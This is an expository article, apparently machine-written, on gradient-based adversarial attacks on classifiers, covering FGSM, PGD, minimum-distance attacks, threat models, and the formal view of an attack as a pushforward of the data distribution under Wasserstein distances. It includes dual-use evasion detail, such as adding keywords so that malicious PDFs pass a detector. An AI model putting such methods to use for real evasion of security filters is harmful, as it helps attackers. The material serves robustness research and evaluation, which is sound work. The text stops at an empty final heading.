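# Gradient-based adversarial attacks and their formal treatment as distributions over inputs

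## Classifiers, input gradients, budgets and distributions

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker differentiates a measure of the model's error with respect to the input, then moves the input in a direction that increases the error. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the image classifier GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph of a panda by shifting its pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

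Some researchers study these attacks because criminals might use them. Others want to know the worst a model can do, which random testing is bad at finding. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

An attack can also be viewed as changing a whole collection of images into a new one. Much of the theory of adversarial attacks uses this view, and optimal transport provides tools for measuring how far apart the two collections are.

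### One loss, two gradients

A classifier takes an input x, such as a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how badly the classifier does on an input whose true label is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to y. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

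The loss depends on the classifier's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and on the input. In training, engineers keep the data fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the average loss over the training set. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. This input gradient has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes either gradient efficiently.

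A linear classifier with weights w = (2, 4, −2, −1) receives an image of four grey pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4), where 0 is black and 1 is white. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds the results, and predicts class A if the total is positive and class B if it is negative. Here the total is 0.4 + 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. Softmax for two classes turns this into a probability of 0.69 for A, and if A is the true label, the loss is 0.37. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −0.31 times the image, and the gradient with respect to the image is −0.31 times the weights, or (−0.62, −1.24, 0.62, 0.31). To raise the loss, an attacker should therefore darken the first two pixels and brighten the last two. For equal small changes, the second pixel has the largest effect. The input gradient of a linear classifier is always a multiple of w, but in a neural network its direction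 changes from image to image, and it describes the loss only near the image where the attacker computed it.

### Norms, dual norms and the fixed budget

The attacker adds a perturbation v to the input x to get x + v. The size of v depends on the norm used to measure it. For v = (0.02, −0.02, 0.04, −0.01), the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry, is 0.04. The Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, is 0.05. The sum norm, the sum of the absolute values, is 0.09.

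Each norm has a dual norm, which measures the largest effect a perturbation of size one can have for a given gradient. In the toy classifier, v changes the total by the inner product of w and v, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The dual norm of w is the largest value of this inner product over all v of size one.

| Norm that limits v | Best v of size one | Inner product with w | Dual norm |
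|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 9 | Sum |
| Euclidean | (0.4, 0.8, −0.4, −0.2) | 5 | Euclidean |
| Sum | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | Maximum |

Under the maximum norm, the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount, which raises the total by 2 + 4 + 2 + 1. Under the sum norm, the sizes of all the changes can add up to at most one unit, so the attacker does best by changing only the pixel with the largest weight. To lower the total, the attacker reverses the sign of each change.

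A fixed budget ε limits the size of v for each input separately. With ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm, the attacker can lower the total of 0.8 by 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, which makes it negative and flips the prediction to B. The same ε in the Euclidean norm lowers the total by only 0.5, and the prediction stays correct. A budget is therefore meaningful only with a stated norm. For a general classifier, the attacker looks for the v within budget that makes the loss at x + v as large as possible. Godbout, Mercier and Raparthy (2021), in *Adversarial Examples*, add the condition that x + v must still be an image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) searches for this v in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) in many small ones.

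Budgets for images are usually written as fractions of 255, such as 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get numbers between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) in the maximum norm lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 levels, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack, uses this budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Its other budget for CIFAR-10, 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, allows quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, three for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. Moving all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget.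 An attacker who changes only one value, however, can move it by 127 levels and stay within that budget.

Croce and colleagues explain that the established budgets are meant to be small enough to leave the true label unchanged. They may still be unrealistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is too strong, because even simple detectors catch almost all the images that a standard set of attacks produces at that size. In some fields the change need not be small. A malware author, for example, can alter much of a file as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails against small, well-defined perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. This is a reasonable argument for using such budgets to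 find weaknesses, but it doesn't show that a model that withstands small perturbations is safe.

### What attackers know and what they want

These attacks happen after training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies them as evasion and distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and any defence, and can compute the input gradient exactly. A query attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, as a customer of a cloud service does. If the outputs include probabilities, the attacker can still estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value slightly, dividing the change in loss by the size of the nudge, and repeating this for every value. On a CIFAR-10 image this takes about 3,000 queries for one gradient. A transfer attacker computes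 the attack on a different model, the surrogate, and tries the result on the target. Papers classify attackers' access in several ways. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists white-box, gray-box, black-box and no-box access, where no-box attackers have no direct access to the target.

Most evaluations use white-box attackers, although few real attackers know so much about the model. Carlini and colleagues justify this choice by arguing that designs leak, so a defence should not depend on secrecy, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. They also argue that a model that withstands every white-box attacker withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

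Attackers also differ in aim. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where C is the classifier's prediction, an untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, C(x + v) ≠ y, while a targeted attacker wants a particular wrong answer, C(x + v) = y\*. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) note in *Adversarial flows* that the mathematics is nearly the same for both. The untargeted attacker raises the loss for the true label, and the targeted attacker lowers the loss for y\*. In practice the difference can matter a lot, since someone who wants a malware detector to pass a malicious program gains nothing from making it flag a harmless one.

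### Data as a distribution

The data distribution P is a probability distribution over labelled inputs (x, y). For a system that classifies photographs, P covers every photograph it might receive, each with its correct label and its frequency. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) write a classifier's accuracy as the probability under P that it classifies an input correctly. Researchers don't know P, so they use a test set in its place. The empirical distribution of a test set with N labelled inputs gives each one probability 1/N, which is 0.0001 for the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

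An attack map T sends each labelled input (x, y) to its attacked version (x + v, y), where v may depend on both x and y. The pushforward T#P is the distribution that results from drawing a labelled input from P and applying T to it. The probability of a region under T#P is the probability, under P, of the set of points that T sends into that region.

Suppose P gives probability 1/3 to each of three inputs, the numbers 0, 1 and 4, which all have the same label. Let T send 0 to 1, leave 1 where it is, and send 4 to 6. Then T#P has probability 2/3 at 1 and 1/3 at 6, because the probabilities of the two inputs now at 1 add up. T#P alone does not show that half of the probability at 1 came from 0.

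The average loss of a classifier under attack, with data drawn from P, equals its ordinary average loss on data drawn from T#P. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) uses this equality to treat an attack as a change in the data distribution. Older statistical methods then apply, provided they account for the new distribution's dependence on the classifier.

### Couplings and Wasserstein distances

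Measuring how far T#P lies from P requires a plan for turning P into T#P. A coupling of P and another distribution Q is a plan for turning P into Q. It specifies how much probability moves from each starting point to each destination, so that the total leaving each point is its probability under P and the total arriving at each point is its probability under Q. In the example, T gives the coupling 0 → 1, 1 → 1 and 4 → 6. Another coupling of the same two distributions is 0 → 1, 1 → 6 and 4 → 1. A coupling may also split the probability at one point among several destinations, which a map cannot do.

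The Wasserstein distance W_p, for a number p of at least 1, is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W_p(P, Q) = (least average of distance^p over all couplings)^(1/p)

W_∞ is the largest distance that any probability mass moves under the transport plan that makes this distance as small as possible. It does not depend on the average distance moved.

In the coupling that T supplies, the journeys have lengths 1, 0 and 2. In the other coupling they have lengths 1, 5 and 3. On a line, the plan that keeps the points in order is always the cheapest, and that is T's. Therefore:

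- W_1 = (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1
- W_2 = √((1 + 0 + 4)/3) ≈ 1.29
- W_∞ = 2, since the probability at 6 must come from somewhere and the nearest starting point is 4.

W_p never decreases as p increases. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (Zhu, Zhang and Evans, 2020) defines W_∞ as the limit of W_p as p goes to infinity.

The choice of p determines what kind of attacker a distance describes. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a limit of ε on W_∞ restricts each input's perturbation to ε. This is a fixed budget. A limit of δ on W_p with a finite p restricts an average, so the attacker can move some inputs far and others hardly at all. This is a shared budget. The map T fits within a shared budget of 1 under W_1 but breaks a fixed budget of 1, because one point moves by 2. W_1 can be much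 smaller than W_∞. Weigand and colleagues give an example in which a share 1/n of the probability sits at distance 1 from all the rest. For a test set of 10,000 images, this corresponds to an attack that moves a single image by 1. Its W_1 is 0.0001 and its W_∞ is 1, and W_∞ stays at 1 however large the test set grows.

A map can also move points further than the distance between the two distributions. If T swaps the inputs at 0 and 1 and leaves 4 alone, T#P is the same as P and every Wasserstein distance between them is zero, even though two inputs have moved. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) treats such movement as waste by the attacker.

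### Why labels stay put

The points in P are pairs of an input and a label, so a distance between distributions needs a distance between pairs. Bai and colleagues use the norm of x − x′ when the labels agree and infinity when they differ. Without the infinite distance, an attacker could cause an error by changing the label instead of the input. For example, changing the label of a correctly classified cat photograph to "dog" would count as an error, even though the image and the classifier's prediction stay the same.

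Because changing a label has infinite cost, a coupling that sends any probability from one label to another has an infinite average cost and an infinite greatest distance, so no finite budget allows it. Weigand and colleagues prove that two distributions at a finite distance must give every label the same total probability. If the input at 4 in the example had a different label from the other two, the coupling 0 → 1, 1 → 6, 4 → 1 would have infinite cost. The cost of T's coupling would not change, since T never changes a label.

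### Theorems, experiments and systems in use

Theorems about attacks hold for every model and distribution that meet their conditions, but those conditions can limit their practical use. Bai and colleagues, for instance, assume that the loss cannot change faster than some fixed rate as the input changes, and their formula for the damage becomes exact only as the budget shrinks to zero. Nobody can compute such rates well for real networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite upper bounds of around a million for AlexNet, an early image classifier. A theorem with a constant that large may be true of AlexNet without being useful to an engineer.

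Controlled experiments fix the model, the data, the attack and the budget, and measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. An adversarial example within the budget proves that the model is vulnerable at that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust there, because a better attack might succeed. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robust accuracy under any particular attack as an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Some defences stop gradient-based attacks by making the gradients uninformative (gradient masking), but the adversarial examples still exist. Certified methods instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is often far below the true value.

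Observations of systems in use can show that an attack works through a camera, or against a commercial service whose weights are secret. They seldom come with a known budget or a fair sample of attempts, and a lack of reported attacks may mean only that nobody looked. Comparing their success rates with laboratory figures is also risky, since, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns, such rates have meaning only for a stated kind of attacker with a stated aim. NIST notes that developers tend to adopt defences because they appear to work in practice, without a proof of security, and that new attacks may defeat them.

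## How gradient attacks are derived

### Evasion before FGSM

Gradient attacks began in malware detection. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) studied filters that give each file a score and block it if the score is positive. The attacker looks for the lowest score within a maximum distance of the original file. The algorithm, which has the same structure as PGD, takes a step of fixed length against the gradient of the score, moves the point back to the edge of the allowed region if the step went outside it, and repeats until the score stops falling.

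Biggio and colleagues mainly tested the attack on PDF files, which the filter represented as counts of about 100 keywords. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking it, so the attack could only increase the counts, up to a limit on the total number of keywords added. Against a linear filter, the attack added the keyword with the most favourable weight until its count reached a cap, then moved to the next. This is the best strategy under the sum norm, and five to ten additions were nearly always enough. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade. The researchers attributed this to flat regions of the network's output, where the gradient is close to zero and the attack stops after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless files, the attack no longer stalled and evasion rose. Part of the networks' apparent robustness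 was therefore due to what was later called gradient masking.

According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), this was the first optimisation-based evasion of a learning algorithm, and it preceded the discovery of adversarial examples for deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found those soon afterwards, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label, and got AlexNet to label a random selection of photographs "ostrich" with changes that were hard to see. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that needs many gradient computations per image, whereas FGSM needs only one.

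### One step under each norm

Write L(x) for the loss at an input x, with the label and the model's weights fixed, and g for its gradient at x. For a small perturbation v,

L(x + v) ≈ L(x) + g·v

The attacker cannot change L(x), so the task is to make the inner product g·v as large as possible. If the maximum norm of v may be at most ε, each entry v_i can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other entries do. The product g_i v_i is largest when v_i has the same sign as g_i and the full size ε, and it then equals ε|g_i|. Doing this for every entry gives

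v = ε sign(g), with g·v = ε(|g_1| + … + |g_n|)

This is FGSM, and the second expression is the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts. The allowed region is a cube around x, and Weigand and colleagues point out that FGSM goes to one of its corners, using the whole budget at once. The choice of corner depends only on the signs of the gradient. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software package for running attacks, gives a formula that leaves out the sign and adds εg. This is a different attack, and it is much weaker on inputs the model classifies confidently, because the gradient of the cross-entropy is tiny there.

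Under the Euclidean norm, making one entry of v larger leaves less of the budget for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·v is at most ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂, the product of the two vectors' Euclidean lengths, with equality when they point the same way. The best perturbation is therefore v = εg/‖g‖₂, and the predicted gain is ε‖g‖₂. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists this as the "Fast Gradient L2" method, along with a variant that divides g by its largest absolute entry. The variant stays within a maximum-norm budget but uses the full ε only where g is largest in absolute value, so to first order its gain can't exceed that of FGSM.

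For a general norm, write v = εu, where u has size at most one. The largest possible g·u is by definition the dual norm of g, written ‖g‖\*, so the best gain is ε‖g‖\*. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, a set of lecture slides, uses this argument for linear models under the maximum norm. For the p-norm, (Σ|v_i|^p)^(1/p) with p between 1 and infinity, the dual is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the best perturbation is

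v_i = ε sign(g_i) (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

Setting p = 2 gives the Euclidean formula. As p grows, q approaches 1, the exponent approaches 0, and every non-zero entry of the perturbation approaches ±ε, as in FGSM. As p falls towards 1, almost the whole budget goes to the largest entry of the gradient.

Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes, shows when a single step is exact. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the margin be the label times the score, so that a positive margin means a correct prediction. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). With weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and no constant term, the input (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) with label +1 has a margin of 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3. A budget of ε = 0.1 has these effects:

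| Norm that limits v | Best perturbation | Fall in margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Euclidean | (−0.087, 0.044, −0.022) | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Sum | (−0.1, 0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Only the maximum-norm attack causes an error. It raises the loss by 0.164, from 0.554 to 0.718. The linear approximation gives a rise of 0.149, which is slightly too low because the logarithmic curve bends upwards. FGSM still finds the worst perturbation within the budget, because the loss depends on the input only through the margin, which is exactly linear in the input.

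Goodfellow and colleagues use this to write the worst-case loss of logistic regression without any search, as log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training on this loss resembles the older practice of adding a ‖w‖₁ penalty to the loss. But here the penalty is inside the logarithm, so its effect fades once the margin is large, while the older penalty applies however large the margin is.

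With three or more classes, one gradient step on the cross-entropy may miss the worst perturbation even if all the scores are linear, because the gradient mixes the directions towards the different wrong labels. In this linear case, an attacker can find the worst perturbation exactly by taking one step for each wrong label, using the gradient of that label's score minus the true label's score, and keeping the best result.

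### The linear explanation and its critics

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such small changes work because adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability. Test images almost never land in a pocket, yet there is one near almost every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. They did not explain how training would produce these pockets. The idea was also hard to reconcile with their own experiments, in which linear classifiers of handwritten digits, whose boundaries are flat, had adversarial examples too.

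Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that linearity causes adversarial examples. If a linear score has n weights with an average size of m, FGSM changes it by εmn. The perturbation's maximum norm stays at ε as n grows, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to n. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the change is about 0.001 for four pixel values and 0.96 for the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. If every weight has size 0.01 and each of the 3,072 values instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55.

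Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for a linear explanation of adversarial examples to apply. Engineers favour components such as the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. When Goodfellow's team moved an image of a digit along its FGSM direction, the class scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong predictions filled long unbroken stretches rather than isolated pockets. The explanation also accounts for adversarial examples that fool several models, since models trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights.

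Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the argument from dimension. They argue that the score is also a sum over all the pixels, so it grows with the number of pixels too, and the ratio of the attack's effect to the score stays the same. To test this, they enlarged images of the digits 3 and 7 from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. At both sizes, it took a change of about 0.16 per pixel to make the classifier misclassify 99% of the test digits. The experiment refutes the claim that more pixels always make a classifier more vulnerable. However, enlarging an image adds almost no information, so the score is bound to grow as fast as the attack's effect. If the extra pixels held detail unrelated to the class, their contributions to the score would mostly cancel, while every pixel with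 a non-zero weight would add to the attack's effect.

Their second objection, which is harder to answer, is that linearity and high dimension together are not enough to cause adversarial examples. They built two classes of 100 × 100 images in which the left half is random noise and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images has 10,000 inputs but ignores the left half. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, and a person couldn't name the class of that image either, so it is not an adversarial example.

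Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary lies close to the data because it is tilted in directions in which the data hardly vary. For example, if two classes are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that the second pixel is zero in every image, weights of (1, 0) and (1, 10) both classify all the data correctly. But the first boundary is at distance 1 from the data, and the second is at 1/√101, or about 0.1. A penalty on large weights favours the first, and in their experiments stronger penalties made linear classifiers less vulnerable.

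For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is the input's margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues describe how this norm can grow with dimension. Tanay and Griffin add that the margin may grow too, and that training can increase the norm without affecting accuracy.

Another objection is that networks may not be linear near an image. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding every linear piece that a straight line crosses. Lines from an image to its successful FGSM version crossed many pieces. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction. The pieces could still have had nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur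 also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line, which differed from it by more than 250% on average.

They conclude that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. The measurements do rule out the strict version, in which an image and its adversarial example share one linear piece. But FGSM can succeed under a weaker condition. The change in loss from x to x + v equals the average of the gradient's inner product with v along the line between them, and that average can stay positive even if the gradient changes a great deal in size and direction. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence against FGSM as an accurate model of the loss than against FGSM as an attack.

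### Many small steps

If the gradient changes along the way, it makes sense to recompute it. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats small FGSM steps and clips the result to the budget after each. PGD, in its usual form, adds a random start:

1. Choose a starting perturbation v at random within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + v.
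3. Add α sign(g) to v under the maximum norm, or αg/‖g‖₂ under the Euclidean norm, where α is the step size.
4. Return to the allowed region. Under the maximum norm, clip every entry of v to between −ε and ε. Under the Euclidean norm, rescale v to length ε if it is longer than that. Then clip x + v so that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, keeping the most damaging v found.
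6. Restart from a new random point if the budget for computation allows, and count the attack as a success if any run causes an error.

Cevher points out that "descent" is the wrong word, since the attack increases the loss, and that using the gradient's sign in step 3 departs from the textbook method, which adds a multiple of the gradient itself. He also shows that FGSM is a special case of the textbook method. If the method starts at v = 0 and takes a step so long that every entry overshoots the budget, clipping leaves exactly ε sign(g).

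A bound on curvature shows how much extra steps can reduce the error of the linear approximation. Suppose the gradient, measured in the dual norm, changes by at most β times the distance moved. The linear approximation over a step of length s is then wrong by at most βs²/2, so a single step of length ε can be wrong by up to βε²/2. Splitting it into K steps of length ε/K, with a fresh gradient each time, reduces the bound on the total error to βε²/(2K), but takes K gradient computations instead of one. As the steps shrink towards zero, the path approaches a continuous curve. If β is zero, the loss is linear and the extra steps have no benefit.

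A loss with one peak shows the difference between FGSM and PGD. Suppose that changing a single pixel by v changes the loss by v − 8v², and that ε = 0.1. The largest possible gain is 0.031, at v = 0.0625. The gradient at zero is positive, so FGSM moves to v = 0.1, where the gain is 0.02. PGD with steps of 0.01 moves from zero to 0.07, just past the peak, and then alternates between 0.06 and 0.07, where the gain is within 2% of the maximum. Sign steps don't shrink near a peak, so implementations either reduce the step size α over time or keep the best point found so far.

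Real networks have this kind of curvature. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the usual reference for PGD, reports adversarial perturbations whose inner product with the gradient at the original image is negative. FGSM cannot find these, because the inner product of its perturbation with that gradient is positive unless the gradient is zero. Perturbations also aligned less with the initial gradient as the budget grew, so extra steps should matter most at large budgets.

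The step size and the number of steps must be chosen together, because their product limits how far an attack can move each pixel. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* changed each pixel value by one level out of 255 per step and used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, with ε measured in levels. For ε = 8, this gives 10 steps, which is enough to reach the edge of the budget from the original image but can be too few from a random start, which may lie 16 levels from the opposite edge.

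Random starts and restarts guard against stopping at a poor local maximum of the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The paper takes this as evidence that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. The clustering suggests that more restarts of the same kind would gain little on those models, but it can't rule out a higher maximum that gradient steps rarely reach. On a model with masked gradients, every run might fail in the same way.

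Attackers can also replace parts of the algorithm. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) splits published attacks into interchangeable components. It notes that nearly all of these attacks use plain gradient steps, although Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each entry, often finds adversarial examples sooner. It also warns that clipping can interfere with some optimisers.

The choice of loss can matter more than the optimiser. The attacker wants a wrong prediction, and maximising cross-entropy does not always produce one. Cevher gives an example with four classes. Suppose the image shows a dog. One perturbation leads the model to give probability 0.49 to "dog" and 0.51 to "cat", which is an error with a loss of 0.71. Another leads to 0.26 for "dog" and 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for the others, which is still a correct prediction but has a loss of 1.35. An attack that maximises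 cross-entropy therefore selects the second perturbation, although only the first causes an error.

A better objective is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the true label, which is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. Cevher recommends running a separate attack toward each wrong label and keeping the perturbation with the largest difference, which takes nine runs on CIFAR-10. Using scores also avoids the flat regions that stalled Biggio and colleagues' attack, at least when the flatness comes only from converting scores into probabilities at the final step.

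### The smallest change that succeeds

Minimum-distance attacks turn the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget and maximising the loss, they look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Szegedy and colleagues wrote the targeted version as

minimise ‖v‖₂ subject to C(x + v) = y\* and every pixel value of x + v lying between 0 and 1

The model's prediction, C, stays constant and then jumps as the input changes, so its gradient can't guide a search for an input that meets the condition on C. Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised c‖v‖ + L(x + v, y\*), where L(x + v, y\*) is the loss for the wanted label and c is a positive number that sets how much weight the size of the perturbation gets. If c is too large, the resulting perturbation is too small to change the label. If c is too small, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than it needs to be. The attacker tries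 different values of c and keeps the adversarial example closest to x. Szegedy and colleagues note that this method would give the exact answer for a convex loss, which has no local minima other than the global one, but gives an approximation for neural networks.

Carlini and Wagner improved on this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), with attacks for the Euclidean norm, the maximum norm and the number of changed pixels. They kept the search over a constant but replaced cross-entropy with a difference between class scores. In its basic form, this term drops to zero once the label has changed, so the optimiser then only has to shrink the perturbation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the attack defeated defensive distillation, then the leading defence, within a year of its appearance.

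DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) uses the geometry of linear classifiers and needs no constant. At the current point, it replaces each score with its linear approximation, computes the distance to the boundary with each wrong label, and steps to the nearest boundary. It repeats this until the classifier's actual prediction changes. On a linear classifier, the first step lands exactly on the boundary. In the logistic regression example, the margin of 0.3 and the weight length of 2.29 put the boundary at a Euclidean distance of 0.131, and the step is (−0.114, 0.057, −0.029). On a curved boundary, DeepFool can stop further away than necessary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) refines the method by pulling each step back towards the original image and restarting at random points half as far away as the best adversarial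 example so far.

The smallest change that causes a misclassification is of little use to someone trying to get past a working filter. Biggio and colleagues considered modelling an attacker who looks for this change but decided against it, because a point that only just crosses the boundary fails as soon as the defender shifts the threshold slightly. Their attacker uses the full budget to make the classifier confidently misclassify the input. Minimum distances are more useful for measuring a model's robustness.

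They are useful because they contain the answer for every fixed budget. Let r(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify x, with r(x) = 0 if the model is already wrong. A perfect attacker with budget ε succeeds on x exactly when some error lies within ε, in other words when r(x) ≤ ε. Therefore

robust accuracy at ε = probability that r(x) > ε

Suppose four inputs to the logistic regression classifier have margins of 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and 1.2, and the limits on pixel values don't constrain the attack. Under the maximum norm, dividing the positive margins by 3.5 gives distances of 0.086, 0.143 and 0.343. The second input is already misclassified, so its distance is 0. Robust accuracy is therefore 75% at ε = 0.05, 50% at ε = 0.1 and 25% at ε = 0.2. Running one minimum-distance attack per input gives robust accuracy at every ε, while PGD needs a new run for each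 ε.

Real attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the robust accuracy curve they produce lies on or above the true one. PGD and a minimum-distance attack can fail on different inputs, so counting an input as robust only if both attacks fail on it gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy at the chosen ε.

Some papers report only the average minimum distance, but models with the same average can differ in robust accuracy at a particular budget. Suppose one model has minimum distances of 0.05 and 0.35 on two inputs, and another has 0.2 on both. Both average 0.2, but at ε = 0.1 the first model has a robust accuracy of 50% and the second 100%.

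## An attack as a map that moves the data distribution

A perfect attacker with a fixed budget solves a separate problem for every input: find the point within ε of x where the loss is highest. Let L(x, y) be the classifier's loss at input x when the true label is y. The average damage over the data is the expected worst-case loss,

E_P[ max L(x + v, y) over all v of size at most ε ]

where E_P is the average over labelled inputs drawn from P.

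### The pushforward identity

Let x\* be a point within ε of x where the loss is highest, and let the attack map T send (x, y) to (x\*, y). Then

E_P[ max L(x + v, y) ] = E_{T#P}[ L(x, y) ]

In the proof in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, the maximum on the left equals L(x\*, y), the loss at T(x, y), by the choice of x\*. Drawing from T#P means drawing from P and applying T, so the average of the loss at T(x, y) over P equals the average loss over T#P.

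In the earlier example, T sent the inputs 0, 1 and 4 to 1, 1 and 6. If the loss is 0.2 at 1 and 0.8 at 6, the average loss over the three attacked inputs is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8)/3 = 0.4. The distribution T#P has probability 2/3 at 1 and 1/3 at 6, so the expected loss under it is also (2/3)(0.2) + (1/3)(0.8) = 0.4.

Pairing each input x with T(x) also gives a coupling of P and T#P in which no input moves further than ε, so the Wasserstein distance W_p between them is at most ε for every p. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* uses the p = 1 case to bound the expected worst-case loss by the highest average loss under any distribution within W_1 distance ε of P. This bound can be much too high, because some distributions within that distance are ones that an attacker limited to moving each input by at most ε cannot produce.

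### The worst distribution within ε

With W_∞ in place of W_1, the bound becomes an equality. Weigand and colleagues prove that

E_P[ max L(x + v, y) ] = max E_Q[ L(x, y) ] over all Q with W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ε

and that T#P is a distribution that reaches the maximum on the right. They assume that the loss is continuously differentiable and that moving probability from one label to another has infinite cost.

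Since T#P lies within W_∞ distance ε of P, the right-hand side is at least as large as the left. To prove the reverse inequality, we use the fact that for any Q within that distance, some coupling turns P into Q without moving any probability further than ε or changing a label. The probability at (x, y) may be split among many points, but each is within ε of x and has label y, so its loss is at most the worst-case loss at (x, y). Averaging over all starting points shows that Q's average loss is at most the left-hand side. For example, if half of the probability at x goes to a point with loss 0.3 and half to a point with loss 0.9, sending all of it to the second point raises the average from 0.6 to 0.9 and still moves nothing further than ε.

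Attacking every input separately is therefore the same problem as choosing the worst distribution near the data, so adversarial training with a fixed budget is a case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). For finite p the two problems differ, because the attacker can move one input less in order to move another further. A pushforward can still be the worst distribution, as Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove for an attacker whose objective includes a W_2 penalty.

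### Choosing the worst points consistently

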